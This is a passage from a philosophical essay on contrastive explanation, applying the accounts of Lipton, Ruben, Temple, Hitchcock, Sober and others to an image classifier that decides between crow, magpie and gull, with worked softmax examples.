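Miller adds that a cause counts as an explanation only for someone who didn't already know it. People who ask about a photograph can usually see that the bird has a black belly, but they don't know how the classifier treats black bellies. For such cases, Miller allows an explanation to include a statement about the model itself. In his example, someone knows the value of every variable in a system that checks labels, but not the system's rule for passing them, so the explanation states the rule.

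### Keeping what the two sides share

Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, replace causes with logical consequence. An instance, such as a photograph, is a set of statements S, and each class has a formula that is true of exactly the instances in that class. The answer has three parts: θ for the fact's side, θ′ for the foil's side and χ for what both share. For two actual instances S and S′, with φ true of the first and ψ of the second, the requirement is:

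S ⊨ θ ∧ χ ⊨ φ ∧ ¬ψ

S′ ⊨ θ′ ∧ χ ⊨ ¬φ ∧ ψ

Here ⊨ means "entails" and ∧ means "and". The first line requires that θ and χ are true of S and guarantee that it has φ and not ψ, and the second sets the corresponding requirement for S′. The shortest qualifying triple is chosen, and if several are equally short, the one with the most in χ is chosen.

The term χ is added to Lipton's and Miller's accounts to keep features that both cases share but that the explanation may still need. Suppose someone asks why one animal is a cat and another a dog. Neither can fly, so "cannot fly" is not a difference between them, and Miller's definition would drop it. But the explanation may still need it to rule out crows.

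Geibinger and colleagues define five problems. One is the problem for two instances. Another is to find the whole difference between two classes, and a third is to find a single shortest property that separates them. The other two concern one instance and a foil that didn't happen. The counterfactual contrastive problem is to find short reasons for each class, and the counterfactual difference problem is to find the smallest change to the instance.

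The last two can give different answers, as Geibinger and colleagues show with seabirds. A classifier calls a bird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. It calls a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a white body with webbed feet or a grey wing. A large white bird with a pouch and webbed feet, but no grey wing, is therefore classified as a pelican. The smallest change that would make it a seagull is to remove the pouch and make the bird small. But the shortest reasons contrast "pouch" with "no pouch, small, grey wing", because a grey wing takes fewer words than a white body and webbed feet. The second answer therefore includes a grey wing, which the bird wouldn't need because it already has a white body and webbed feet.

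For the bird in the garden, both problems contrast the missing wing patch with a present one, but they differ in χ. In the smallest-change version, χ lists all five other features, since the answer has to describe the whole photograph. In the version with the shortest reasons, χ contains only the black belly. Whatever the other features are, a black belly guarantees "crow" without a wing patch and "magpie" with one. This is arguably the best short answer so far, because it gives the birdwatcher's reason and also includes the belly.

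Such answers can be hard to compute. For propositional logic, Geibinger and colleagues prove that deciding whether an answer of a given length exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than those in NP, because even checking a proposed answer means ruling out every counterexample. For the two problems with a hypothetical foil, the proof covers only a simplified version in which each part of the answer is a plain list of feature values.

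They tried three of the five problems on small decision trees trained on standard datasets of irises, wines and glass. One tree classified an iris as versicolor rather than virginica. The answer to why was that its petals were at most 1.65 cm wide, and the shared part was that they were between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long. (According to the accompanying discussion, a longer petal would have made it virginica, but by the paper's own formulas the flower would have stayed versicolor and needed a wider petal instead.) The variables here are yes-or-no tests that the tree itself applies, so what the classifier uses is already known, whereas an image network has no such list of tests.

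### Two applicants and one set of rules

Two other accounts use description logics, the formal languages behind many medical and scientific databases. These languages express general rules and facts about individuals, and a program called a reasoner derives what follows from them. Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues ask in *Can You Tell the Difference?* (2025) why one individual belongs to a class and another doesn't.

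In their example, applicants get an interview if they are qualified and have published in a journal. Leading a group or having funding makes someone qualified, and postdocs can't lead groups. Alice has published in a journal, leads a group and has funding. Bob is a postdoc with a conference paper. A system asked why Alice got an interview might answer that she has a journal paper and leads a group. If it is asked separately why Bob didn't get one, it might answer that he would have needed a journal paper and funding. Both answers are correct, but they don't match, because one is about leading a group and the other is about funding.

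Koopmann and colleagues therefore require one pattern for both people, with blanks in place of names: x published at y, y is a journal, and x has funding from z. All three parts are true of Alice. Only the first is true of Bob, so it is the commonality and the other two are the difference. Adding those two to the database for Bob would get him his interview. The pattern also defines correspondence, which Lipton's rule left vague. Two items correspond if they fill the same blank, so Alice's journal corresponds to Bob's conference, and her funder corresponds to a funder he doesn't have.

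The definition also covers conflicts. If leading a group were the only way to be qualified, Bob's half of the pattern would contradict the fact that he is a postdoc, and the explanation would list that fact as one to be given up. Ideally, the difference and the conflicts are as small as possible and the commonality is as large as possible, but an explanation that does better on one of these aims can do worse on another. In the original example, the explanation by funding avoids any conflict, while the explanation by leadership includes more that the two people have in common. The account cannot handle a single case, because it needs a second person such as Bob for comparison, just as Lipton needed Jones.

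*Rethinking Explanations* (2026) argues that the difference condition isn't enough by itself. In its example, a company hires people who are qualified and are experts in AI, and publishing on an AI topic makes someone an expert. Alice and Bob are both qualified, but Alice publishes on machine learning and Bob on pure mathematics. The paper first translates Lipton directly, by listing the reasons why Alice was hired together with something whose absence kept Bob from being hired. The missing item could be that mathematics is an AI topic, since Bob would have been hired if it were. But anyone who reads only that list will wonder what mathematics has to do with the decision, because the list doesn't mention that Bob publishes on it.

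The paper also requires an explanation to separate what is true of the foil from what the foil lacks, and to treat statements as the same if they differ only in the name, such as "Alice is qualified" and "Bob is qualified". The final definition has three parts: what is true only on the fact's side, what is true only on the foil's side, and what the foil lacks. Under this definition, one answer is that Alice publishes on machine learning, nothing further is true of Bob alone, and Bob doesn't publish on machine learning. Preferring explanations whose two sides resemble each other favours this answer.

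The example probably does not count against Lipton. He asked for the absence of a *corresponding* event, and "mathematics is an AI topic" doesn't correspond to anything Alice did. The direct translation omits this requirement, and the rule about names restores it. The example shows that absence without correspondence is too weak a condition, which is also the problem with the many absences that Lavelle and colleagues complained about.

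*Rethinking Explanations* also covers the case closest to "why crow rather than magpie?", where the individual stays the same and the class changes, such as why Bob counts as a theorist rather than an AI expert. This case is harder than comparing two individuals. With two individuals, a program using a simple description logic can quickly find a closely matched explanation by taking the reasons for the first and changing the name. Deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists for two classes is NP-complete even in that logic. The paper's experiments, on 41 databases, compared only pairs of individuals. Explanations took 0.4 seconds each on average and needed only one or two facts about each individual.

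## Is it only two ordinary questions joined together, as Temple and Ruben argued?

Miller, Geibinger and the others who formalised contrastive explanation gave the question "why P rather than Q?" its own definition. Some philosophers think it doesn't need one, because every contrastive explanation reduces to ordinary explanations. If they are right, explaining why the bird classifier output "crow" and why it didn't output "magpie" would fully explain why it output "crow" rather than "magpie".

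Ruben (1990), in *Explaining Explanation*, denies that every why-question has an implicit contrast. If we explain why Carl is a good philosopher by describing his excellent teachers, we needn't be comparing him with anyone. Ruben even reads the Willie Sutton story without a contrast, since he thinks the priest simply wanted to know why Sutton robbed. He accepts that other questions are contrastive, such as why he lives in London rather than Boston, but he argues that their answers also explain ordinary facts.

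### Three reductions

Dennis Temple proposed the simplest reduction in 1988. He argued that to explain why P rather than Q is to explain the fact that P and not-Q. John Carroll defended a similar view in 1997. Ruben had proposed a more demanding reduction in a 1987 article, where the second thing to explain is that P's occurrence "eclipsed" Q's, meaning that it causally or physically prevented Q. In his 1990 book he allowed other relations in place of eclipsing.

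| Reduction | What we have to explain | For the bird in the garden |
|---|---|---|
| Temple (1988), Carroll (1997) | P, and not-Q | Why the classifier output crow, and why it didn't output magpie |
| Ruben (1987) | P, and P's eclipsing Q | Why it output crow, and how this prevented it from outputting magpie |
| Ruben (1990) | An ordinary fact that connects P with not-Q, of which eclipsing is one kind | Depends on which connection we choose |

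Ruben wanted a connection because two separate explanations don't always amount to a contrastive one. Someone who explains why snow is white and why grass isn't red still hasn't explained why snow is white rather than grass being red, if that question means anything at all. Temple could reply that explaining a conjunction takes more than explaining each half. But then, as Ruben points out, the "and" in "P and not-Q" is no longer an ordinary "and", and we probably understand it only because we already understand "rather than".

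This can also happen with sensible questions. In Koopmann and colleagues' example of the job applicants, the separate answers about Alice and Bob were both correct but didn't match.

To show what eclipsing adds, Ruben asks why a stone was in London rather than Boston late one evening in January 1986. Explaining how it got to London isn't enough, since for all we know it was in Boston later that evening. We also need to know that its being in London prevented this. Ruben admits that such information is often trivial.

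Lipton replied within the year in the article *A Real Contrast*. By Ruben's account, Lipton objected that eclipsing can't handle choices, surprises or discriminations. Smith and Jones are a case of discrimination, because one man's paresis doesn't protect the other. Ruben accepted the point and added a second relation for such cases, in which something causally necessary for the fact was absent from the circumstances that led to the foil's not occurring.

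That is nearly Lipton's difference condition, except that Lipton asks only for a cause and Ruben asks for a necessary one. The two philosophers would give the same answer about Smith and Jones. They disagree about whether that answer explains a special contrastive fact or, as Ruben thinks, an ordinary fact about two men. A reduction of this sort would therefore make Lipton's rule a way of finding one type of ordinary explanation, without showing that the rule is wrong.

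Ruben offered no relation for choices or surprises, and Lipton's best-known argument against reduction concerns a choice.

### Jumpers and Candide

One evening Lipton went to see *Jumpers*, a contemporary play, when he could have gone to *Candide*. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it doesn't seem to explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. The contrastive question is easier to answer here than the plain one, which would be impossible if explaining why P rather than Q included explaining P.

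We can build the same case with the bird classifier. Suppose a fence post hides the bird's belly, and the classifier still outputs crow, with scores of 2.8 for crow, 2.3 for magpie and 1.2 for gull. If the post had also hidden the short tail, magpie would have won with 3.1, so the tail explains why the output was crow rather than magpie. But the tail doesn't affect the crow or gull score. Gull lost because of the glossy head, without which it would have won by 2.2 to crow's 1.8. Citing the tail therefore doesn't address gull, much as citing a taste in plays doesn't address the possibility of staying at home.

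Carroll replied that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. This reply has some merit, because Lipton would presumably have gone to *Candide* if he had preferred older plays. The preference was therefore one of the causes of his seeing *Jumpers*, and few explanations mention every cause. By the same reasoning, the short tail explains why the classifier output "crow".

Gijsbers is not persuaded, because a preference only ranks one option above another. He imagines someone who keeps sticking a knife into his own hand and, when asked why, says that putting the hand in a fire would hurt even more. His answer might explain why he uses the knife rather than the fire, but it hardly explains why he is sticking a knife in his hand.

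It seems to me less a dispute about preferences than about how much an explanation has to include.

If one cause is enough to explain "crow", the tail explains it, but so does the glossy head. The joined answer could then cite the head for its first half, even though crow would have scored higher than magpie without it. If an explanation has to include enough causes to determine the output, the tail isn't sufficient and Lipton is right. So the first half of Temple's conjunction either allows causes that the asker doesn't want or requires causes that the asker didn't ask about.

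Ruben accepts a similar point about paresis. Few people with untreated syphilis develop it, so syphilis might fully explain why one man rather than another fell ill without fully explaining why he fell ill. Ruben concludes that we can explain "P and not-Q" without explaining P. This protects the conjunction from Lipton's argument, but it makes the "and" even stranger. Carroll later rejected the example in *The Two Dams and That Damned Paresis* (1999), using a hypothetical case about two dams to argue that philosophers were wrong to assume that syphilis explains why one man, rather than others without syphilis, had paresis.

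A contrastive question can also be harder than the plain one. Lipton points out that a typical explanation of why the mercury rose in a thermometer takes for granted that the glass didn't break. It explains why the mercury rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. Temple's reduction accounts for this, because its second half requires us to explain why the glass didn't break.

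For the bird classifier, let C, M and G be the scores for crow, magpie and gull, ignoring ties. We can then write out what each explanation has to cover.

| What we want to explain | What has to be true of the scores |
|---|---|
| The classifier output crow | C > M and C > G |
| It did not output magpie | C > M or G > M |
| Given that it output crow, why crow rather than magpie | C > M |

Joining the first two rows gives the first row again, so Temple's second half adds nothing. The first half includes a comparison with gull, which the question about magpies didn't mention. With ImageNet's thousand classes, the first half would include 999 comparisons when the asker wanted one. Christopher Hitchcock's analysis avoids this by letting the explainer assume that either the fact or the foil occurred.

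In the table, "crow and not magpie" is true in exactly the same runs as "crow and not gull", because each is true exactly when the output is crow. If explaining one fact meant explaining every logically equivalent fact, changing the foil could never change the answer. Ruben explicitly avoids that assumption, so this difficulty doesn't refute his view, but reducing the contrastive question to two ordinary ones then requires some way to distinguish these equivalent facts.

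### Does crow's winning prevent magpie's?

Eclipsing may not supply the missing link. The classifier can output only one class, but it isn't obvious that the output "crow" prevents anything. The classifier computes all three scores and then compares them. That comparison makes crow the output and magpie not the output in a single step, so both results are effects of the same scores and neither happens before the other.

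Other programs do have such a stage. Suppose a program checked for a crow first and, if it found one, stopped without checking for a magpie. Its verdict of "crow" would prevent a verdict of "magpie", and Ruben's 1987 analysis would describe the program well.

Ruben could say that physical inconsistency is enough, as it seems to be for the stone. The classifier can't output both crow and magpie, just as the stone can't be in two cities at once. But this is equally true of crow and gull. If the second half of the explanation is only that the classifier outputs one class per run, it will be the same for every foil, and Lipton's objection about Johnson's rivals in the high-altitude race will apply again.

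The crow *score* is a better candidate for what stopped the classifier from outputting magpie. If crow had scored 0 instead of 4.3, with the other scores unchanged, the output would have been magpie, so the high crow score did prevent it. However, 4.3 was high enough only because magpie scored 2.3, so we have to compare the two scores to explain why it was enough.

Softmax makes the classes look more like competitors, because one class's score has a causal influence on another class's probability. Lowering the crow score to 0 would raise magpie's probability from 0.117 to 0.818, although the magpie score would stay at 2.3. But the influence runs both ways. Removing magpie from the list of classes would raise crow's probability from 0.868 to 0.984. Even gull, which came last, slightly lowers the probabilities of the other two.

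Mutual influence of this kind can't explain which class the classifier chose. It isn't necessary for the choice either, since the classifier would give the same output if it skipped softmax and picked the largest score. Softmax changes how much each score affects the probabilities, but it doesn't make the choice of crow a cause of magpie's rejection.

### Adding the same amount to every score

We could also split the question in two by explaining the crow score and the magpie score separately, then combining the explanations. The constant shifts that Wang and Wang describe are an argument against this.

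The amount added to every score can be any function g(x) of the input x. The probabilities and the output are still the same for every photograph, but the attribution of the crow score can change.

For example, suppose a glossy black head adds another 0.5 to all three scores. Its share of the crow score rises from 1.0 to 1.5 and its share of the magpie score from 0.6 to 1.1, but its share of the margin is still 0.4. A more drastic choice is to subtract the crow score from every score, for every photograph.

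| | Crow | Magpie | Gull | Head's share of crow score | Head's share of margin over magpie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Extra 0.5 for a black head | 4.8 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Crow score subtracted from all | 0 | −2.0 | −4.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The classifier in the last row gives every photograph the same label and probabilities as the original does, but its crow score is always 0, so no feature contributes to that score. All the information about the choice between crow and magpie is in the magpie score. If explaining the contrast meant explaining each score separately, the two classifiers would need very different explanations of the same decision, whereas the margin gives the same explanation for both.

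A reductionist can reply that Temple and Ruben wrote about explaining facts and events, and the fact here is that the classifier output "crow". Nobody has to explain the score of 4.3. The shifts don't affect the output, so its explanation needn't change with them. This seems right, and it means the shift argument works only against people who confuse a high score with the highest score. Heat maps computed from a single class's score can lead people to make that mistake, but it isn't part of Temple's analysis.

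The drawback of this reply is that, to explain the output without relying on the arbitrary level of the scores, we have to explain why crow beat magpie and why it beat gull. The plain question then breaks up into contrastive ones, the reverse of what Temple proposed. Gijsbers is more conciliatory, concluding that contrastive explanations are parts of a fuller non-contrastive one.

Ruben's 1990 version fares better. He allows contrastive facts to reduce to relational ones, and "the crow score was higher than the magpie score" is a relational fact with no "rather than" in it. If we already know that the output was crow, explaining this fact answers the question about magpies. The fact doesn't involve the gull score, and the shifts don't affect it. This is probably the best reduction available for a classifier. For a single run, ordinary theories of explanation seem to be enough, which is all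 Ruben claimed. We still have to name the foil before we know which relation to explain, so a defender of contrastive explanation may feel that little has changed.

### When there are only two classes

Ruben calls "the fact that p rather than not-p" a "tedious pleonasm" for the fact that p. Anyone who explains why something happened also explains why it happened rather than not happening.

In a classifier with only two classes, every contrastive question has this form. Suppose we remove gull from the bird classifier. "Not crow" now means "magpie", so "why crow rather than magpie?" asks the same thing as "why crow?" The probability of crow depends only on one margin:

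1 / (1 + exp(−2.0)) = 0.881

Many two-class systems compute one number rather than two scores, and choose one class if it is positive and the other if it is negative. For our birds, that number could be the margin of 2.0. An attribution of that number is already contrastive, so naming the foil adds no information.

*Some Reduction Theorems on "Why?" Questions* uses the same equivalence to argue the opposite, that every why-question is contrastive. If we wonder whether Rex will see a film, we wonder whether or not he will see it, though we leave the second option unstated. In the same way, "why did Rex see it?" means "why did he see it rather than not?" The paper therefore takes the contrastive question as basic, while Ruben takes the plain one. Both views give the same answer for a two-class system, and it is hard to see what in the system could decide between them.

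Part of the same argument is that, when the foil is just the negation of the fact, "favouring" the fact over its alternatives, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen requires of an answer, means only making the fact more probable. This is true with two classes, because whatever raises crow's probability lowers magpie's by the same amount, but it can fail with three. The crow behind the hedge scored 2.8 for crow, 3.1 for magpie and 1.2 for gull. Without the glossy head, the scores would have been 1.8, 2.5 and 2.2. The head therefore raised magpie's probability from 0.447 to 0.529, as gull's fell, but cut magpie's lead over crow from 0.7 to 0.3. So the head counts in favour of magpie when the foil is simply "not magpie", but against it when the foil is crow.

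Comparing two people restores some of this variety even when there are only two outcomes. In Koopmann and colleagues' example, rules decide whether an applicant gets an interview. Adding "rather than no interview" to the question why Alice got an interview is redundant, but adding "rather than Bob" isn't, since both could have had one. The answer is that Alice is qualified and has a journal paper, and neither is true of Bob.

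Now suppose the rules also turned down Carol, who has a journal paper but neither leads a group nor has funding. Alice's journal paper doesn't explain why the rules accepted her rather than Carol, because Carol has one too. The answer is only that Alice is qualified. The explanation differs because Alice is being compared with a different person, even though the two possible outcomes are the same as before.

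Ruben could treat both comparisons as discriminations and apply his second relation. Being qualified is necessary for an interview, Alice is qualified, and Carol isn't. But under his wording we couldn't cite Alice's funding, because leading a group would have qualified her without it. Whether we call the result a contrast or an ordinary fact about two applicants, it answers a different question from the one about a single decision. The rules and Bob's own record are enough to explain what kept him from getting an interview, but to explain why the system treated him differently from Alice, we also have to look at her record.

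## Is it the ordinary question with an added assumption, as Hitchcock argued?

When somebody asks why the classifier output crow rather than magpie, they seem to take it for granted that the output was one of the two. Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, developed an account that makes this assumption explicit. On his view, an explanation cites something that changes the probability of what it explains. A contrastive explanation does this too, but on the assumption that either the fact or the foil occurred. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* (2020), quotes the condition, which we can write as follows:

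X is relevant to "why P rather than Q?" when Pr(P | X, B, P or Q) ≠ Pr(P | B, P or Q)

Pr means probability, the bar means "given", and B stands for background assumptions. The "or" is exclusive, so exactly one of P and Q holds. If we delete "P or Q" from both sides, we get the test for the ordinary question "why P?"

Hitchcock was mainly arguing against philosophers, including Lewis, who accept that we can explain a chance event but deny that we can explain why it happened rather than something else. He calls this position "an untenable compromise", because anyone who allows explanations of chance events should allow contrastive ones too. Reduction wasn't his main concern, but others, including Gijsbers, class his account with those of Temple and Ruben because it turns the contrastive question into an ordinary question about P.

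The added assumption accounts for Lipton's theatre example, in which his preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* but not why he went out. Suppose that on 100 such evenings he stays at home 80 times, sees *Jumpers* 15 times and sees *Candide* 5 times, and that without the preference he would see each play 10 times. Given that he saw one of the two plays, the preference raises the probability that it was *Jumpers* from 0.5 to 0.75. The preference doesn't change the 0.2 probability that he went out, but the explanation doesn't have to cover his going out, because the question already assumes it.

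Lipton had already accepted the added assumption. Miller, in *Contrastive Explanation*, quotes Lipton's 1990 remark that we explain P "given P or Q", and that "an explanation that succeeds with the presupposition will not generally succeed without it". But Lipton called this "a certain type of explanation of P", and he meant his difference condition to specify which type. Hitchcock, by contrast, uses the same test of relevance for all explanations.

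In his 2011 thesis, Gijsbers treats the assumption as a decisive objection to Temple. When we answer a contrastive question, we can take something for granted that we can't when we answer the ordinary question, and joining two ordinary questions with "and" wouldn't change that. Also, once we assume that either P or Q happened, explaining P already explains why Q didn't, so there is no second explanation to add. This seems right, but it hardly counts against Hitchcock, who states the assumption openly and needs only one explanation.

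### Crow, given crow or magpie

Let's treat the softmax probabilities, for now, as the chances that the classifier outputs each class. The probability of crow given that the output was crow or magpie is then

exp(4.3) / (exp(4.3) + exp(2.3)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2.0)) = 0.881

For any two classes, the probability of one given that the answer is one of the two is 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)), which does not depend on the scores of the other classes. If the gull score rose from 0.2 to 10, the plain probability of crow would fall from 0.868 to 0.003, but the probability of crow given crow or magpie would still be 0.881.

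We can apply Hitchcock's condition by comparing the probability of crow when the photograph has a feature with the probability when it lacks that feature. These probabilities differ exactly when learning whether the photograph has the feature would change the probability of crow, as long as the feature was neither certain nor impossible beforehand.

| Change to the photograph | Crow | Crow, given crow or magpie | Crow, given crow or gull |
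|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.868 | 0.881 | 0.984 |
| Remove beak | 0.868 | 0.881 | 0.984 |
| Remove black belly | 0.553 | 0.622 | 0.832 |
| Remove glossy head | 0.755 | 0.832 | 0.891 |
| Remove short tail | 0.759 | 0.769 | 0.984 |
| Remove garden | 0.927 | 0.937 | 0.989 |
| Add white wing patch | 0.180 | 0.182 | 0.931 |

With magpie as the foil, a feature is relevant exactly when its share of the margin isn't zero. Hitchcock's account therefore uses the same quantity as the reading of Lipton's rule that treats the two scores as two histories, but the two accounts select different features. A strict reading of Lipton's rule excludes the glossy head because it raised both scores. The glossy head also raises the probability from 0.832 to 0.881, so Hitchcock can include it without choosing a threshold. He can also include the short tail, which only lowered the magpie score, without the extra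 clause that Lavelle and colleagues had to add to Lipton's rule.

Hitchcock also has to include the garden, although it counted against crow, because his condition requires only that the two probabilities differ, no matter which is larger. Sober makes a related objection. Given that the output was crow or magpie, the probabilities of crow and magpie add up to 1, so whatever changes one changes the other. Hitchcock's condition therefore makes anything relevant to "why crow rather than magpie?" equally relevant to "why magpie rather than crow?" Sober thinks an explanation should instead cite something that distinguishes the fact from the foil.

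We can easily repair part of this by replacing "≠" with ">". The belly, head and tail then favour crow, the garden favours magpie, and swapping crow and magpie in the question also swaps the answers.

The table also illustrates Gijsbers's point about relevance. The tail is relevant to the plain question "why crow?" but not to "why crow rather than gull?" Because the plain question has more alternatives to exclude, it is harder to answer in full but easier to say something relevant about. He therefore warns against treating relevant information as a small explanation.

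Relevance in this sense also depends on what we include in the background B. Suppose that black-bellied birds often sit on gates, and that a gate adds nothing to any score. Learning that the picture contains a gate would make a black belly more likely, and therefore also the output crow. But if we already know all the features that the classifier uses, learning about the gate doesn't change the probability of that output. Those features "screen off" the gate from the output. Hitchcock had given this idea a central role three years earlier in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*, where he proposed a single account of contrast in causal claims and in explanations. In the bird classifier, the margin screens off the whole photograph, because once we know that the margin is 2.0, nothing else about the picture can change the probability of 0.881.

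A contrast can also concern the cause. In a later chapter, also called *Contrastive Explanation*, Hitchcock considers Susan, who was arrested after she stole a bicycle from a sporting goods store. It sounds true that the police arrested her because she stole the bicycle rather than buying it, but false that they arrested her because she stole the bicycle rather than the skis, since they would have arrested her for either. Similarly, the black belly's effect on the probability of crow depends on what we suppose might have been there instead. The table compares it with a missing belly, which adds nothing to any score. If a white belly would have added to the magpie score, the black one made a larger difference than the table shows.

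### How the assumption can remove a cause

Removing both the belly and the head changes the output to gull, so together they are a cause of "crow". But assuming that the output was either crow or magpie rules out gull. Crow still leads magpie by 0.1 after the removal, so under this assumption the belly and head together are no longer a cause.

The effect is less abrupt if we use probabilities. Removing the belly and head lowers the probability of crow, given crow or magpie, from 0.881 to 0.525. The belly and head are therefore still relevant under Hitchcock's condition, but not under a test based on the output.

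Miller tries to prove that the assumption yields exactly the causes that his own definition selects. His Theorem 4 in *Contrastive Explanation* runs:

X = x is an actual cause of φ, assuming φ ⊕ ψ, if and only if ⟨X = x, X = y⟩ is a contrastive cause of ⟨φ, ψ⟩ for some y

Here φ ⊕ ψ means that exactly one of the fact φ and the foil ψ holds. We assume this by excluding every combination of values for which both or neither hold.

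For the bird in the garden, we exclude every combination of features that gives "gull". Two actual causes of "crow" remain: the missing wing patch, and the belly and tail together. These are the same three features that passed Miller's conditions, and the head is correctly left out.

The theorem works less well for the arthropod classifier. If we assume that the output was bee or fly, we can't remove the stinger alone, because the output would then be "unknown". We have to change the stinger and the number of wings together, so they form one joint cause, but Miller lists them as two separate contrastive causes. The two sides of the theorem contain the same features but group them differently, so the theorem is false as stated.

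Lewis's trip raises a more serious problem. Suppose again that he prefers Monash to Oxford and goes only where he is invited, and that only Monash invites him. If we assume that he went to one university or the other, then when we remove the Monash invitation we must also add one from Oxford, since otherwise he would stay at home. The cause is therefore that Monash invited him and Oxford didn't, but Miller's definition includes only the Monash invitation.

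The proof wrongly assumes that any cause we find with the added assumption is at least part of a cause without it. The absence of an Oxford invitation is a counterexample, because without the assumption it does not help cause the trip to Monash.

This failure somewhat favours Hitchcock's approach. With the assumption, we recover both halves of the answer Lipton would give, that one university invited him and the other didn't. But the two accounts differ when both universities invite him, because the Monash invitation is still a cause under the assumption, while Lipton holds that it doesn't explain the choice.

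### If the output is certain, what are the probabilities?

The bird classifier always gives the same output for the same photograph. The probability that it outputs crow for the bird in the garden is therefore 1, and it is still 1 given that it outputs crow or magpie. The figures 0.868 and 0.881 come from numbers the run computes and are not chances of getting a different output. We can still use them to measure how strongly the classifier favours crow, but we are then applying Hitchcock's account only by analogy.

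We could instead use frequencies across many photographs. If we know only that a photograph shows a glossy head, for example, we can ask how often the classifier labels such photographs "crow". Sober assumes that objective probabilities between 0 and 1 are compatible with underlying determinism.

Imagine sixteen photographs taken in the garden, all of birds with beaks. There is one for each combination of having or lacking a black belly, a glossy head, a short tail and a white wing patch.

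| | Crow | Magpie | Gull | Crow, given crow or magpie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a glossy head | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| Without a glossy head | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.286 |

Under Hitchcock's condition, the head is relevant to "why crow rather than magpie?" But adding a glossy head to any of these photographs never changes the classifier's answer from magpie to crow. It changes the answer for the single gull to crow, and because the assumption excludes gulls but not crows, that photograph is then included in the comparison. The head seems to matter to the choice between crow and magpie only because of how we selected the photographs.

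This supports another of Sober's objections. He agrees that "why P rather than Q?" presupposes that P or Q is true, but denies that we must therefore calculate every probability on that assumption. We can ask why Willie Sutton robbed banks rather than candy stores without supposing that he had no other options. The question also presupposes that he robbed banks, and if we calculated on that assumption, the probability that he robbed them would be 1 and nothing could change it.

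Hitchcock could put all the other features into the background B. That would remove the misleading effect, but every probability would then be 0 or 1, or undefined if the output was gull. We would again be editing one photograph and checking whether the output changes.

### A classifier that draws its output at random

Some systems do choose at random. Language models, for instance, often sample the next token from their softmax probabilities. Suppose the bird classifier does the same and, for the bird in the garden, draws magpie, which had a probability of 0.117. We can then ask why it output magpie rather than crow.

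Hitchcock's account applies directly here. Given that the output was either crow or magpie, the probability of magpie was 0.119, and without the garden it would have been 0.063. So the garden is relevant, and we can cite it even though crow was the more likely output.

Sober disagrees. He proposes that X causally explains why P rather than Q only if X, P and not-Q are all true, X adequately describes events or processes that cause both P and not-Q, and X makes P more probable than Q. In his example, neither a coin's bias towards tails nor its fairness explains why it landed heads rather than tails.

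For a classifier that uses softmax, the last requirement means that the margin of the fact over the foil must be positive. Hitchcock instead asks whether X changes the margin. When the classifier draws magpie, the margin over crow is −2.0, so on Sober's view the features and weights don't explain why it drew magpie rather than crow. They can explain why it drew magpie rather than gull, since magpie's probability is 0.117 and gull's is 0.014.

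If the probabilities are all positive and all different, the features and weights explain the output only relative to less probable classes. For example, if a classifier with ImageNet's thousand classes samples its fourth most probable class, the features and weights explain why it chose that class rather than any of the 996 less probable ones, but not why it chose that class rather than one of the top three.

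Sober also argues that raising a probability isn't enough. Suppose you toss a fair coin and it lands heads, when you would otherwise have tossed one biased towards tails. Choosing the fair coin raised the probability of heads, but he denies that it explains why the coin landed heads rather than tails. Similarly, the garden raised the probability of magpie but left it well below that of crow.

But the draw has causes, since computers usually produce "random" numbers with a deterministic procedure. Suppose the program picks a number between 0 and 1 and outputs crow if it is below 0.868, magpie if it is between 0.868 and 0.985, and gull if it is higher. This time the number was 0.9, so the output was magpie. Without the garden, the limit for crow would have been 0.927, so the same number would have given crow. So the garden did make the difference, as Hitchcock's account allows.

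If the number had been 0.95, the output would have been magpie with or without the garden. About half of the numbers that give magpie are like this. The probabilities are the same whichever kind of number is drawn, so we need the number itself to know whether the garden mattered to a particular draw. I think Sober is right that citing the garden and the probabilities doesn't explain this draw, but it doesn't follow that the garden is irrelevant to it.

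Sober's account has an advantage in explaining a single run of a classifier, because it doesn't require the fact and the foil to have separate histories. Sober objects that Lipton's rule does require this, even though one cause often both produces the fact and prevents the foil. If Willie and Sue belong to the same gang and toss a coin to decide which of them will rob the bank, the toss explains why Willie did it rather than Sue. Lipton's rule works if they have never met and only Willie thought of robbing a bank, because their histories are then separate. The activations in one run of a classifier are more like the coin toss, since they contribute to every class's score.

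However, Sober's conditions don't determine which part of the run to mention. When the classifier picks the largest score, the full set of features and weights gives crow a probability of 1 and every other class a probability of 0, so it explains both why the output was crow rather than magpie and why it was crow rather than gull. Sober welcomes this result because he wants to show that deterministic theories explain more contrasts than probabilistic ones. But someone who asks why the output was crow rather than magpie usually wants to hear about only part of the network.

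### Fragments of a full explanation

Gijsbers later came to think the dispute over reduction is merely verbal. On this view, a full explanation of P covers everything that made a difference to P, and a contrastive explanation is the fragment that concerns one foil. We can start with the full explanation and select a fragment, or start with the fragments and combine them.

Softmax allows us to test this. With z for a class's score, the probability of class A is

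p(A) = 1 / (sum over all classes j of exp(z(j) − z(A)))

For the bird in the garden, the sum is 1 + 0.135 + 0.017, where 1 is crow compared with itself, 0.135 comes from the margin over magpie and 0.017 from the margin over gull. Setpal and Liu showed that the plain probability of a class can be derived from its margins over all the foils. With Hitchcock's assumption, we can also derive the contrast between crow and magpie from their plain probabilities. On this evidence, neither kind of question is more basic.

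The fragments also show which alternative each feature counts against, which can't be read from the probability of crow alone. Removing the head lowers that probability to 0.755, and removing the tail lowers it to 0.759, so by this measure the two features seem about equally important. Removing the tail changes only the magpie term, which rises from 0.135 to 0.301. Removing the head raises the magpie term by 0.067 and the gull term by 0.106, so the head did more to keep the gull term down than the magpie term.

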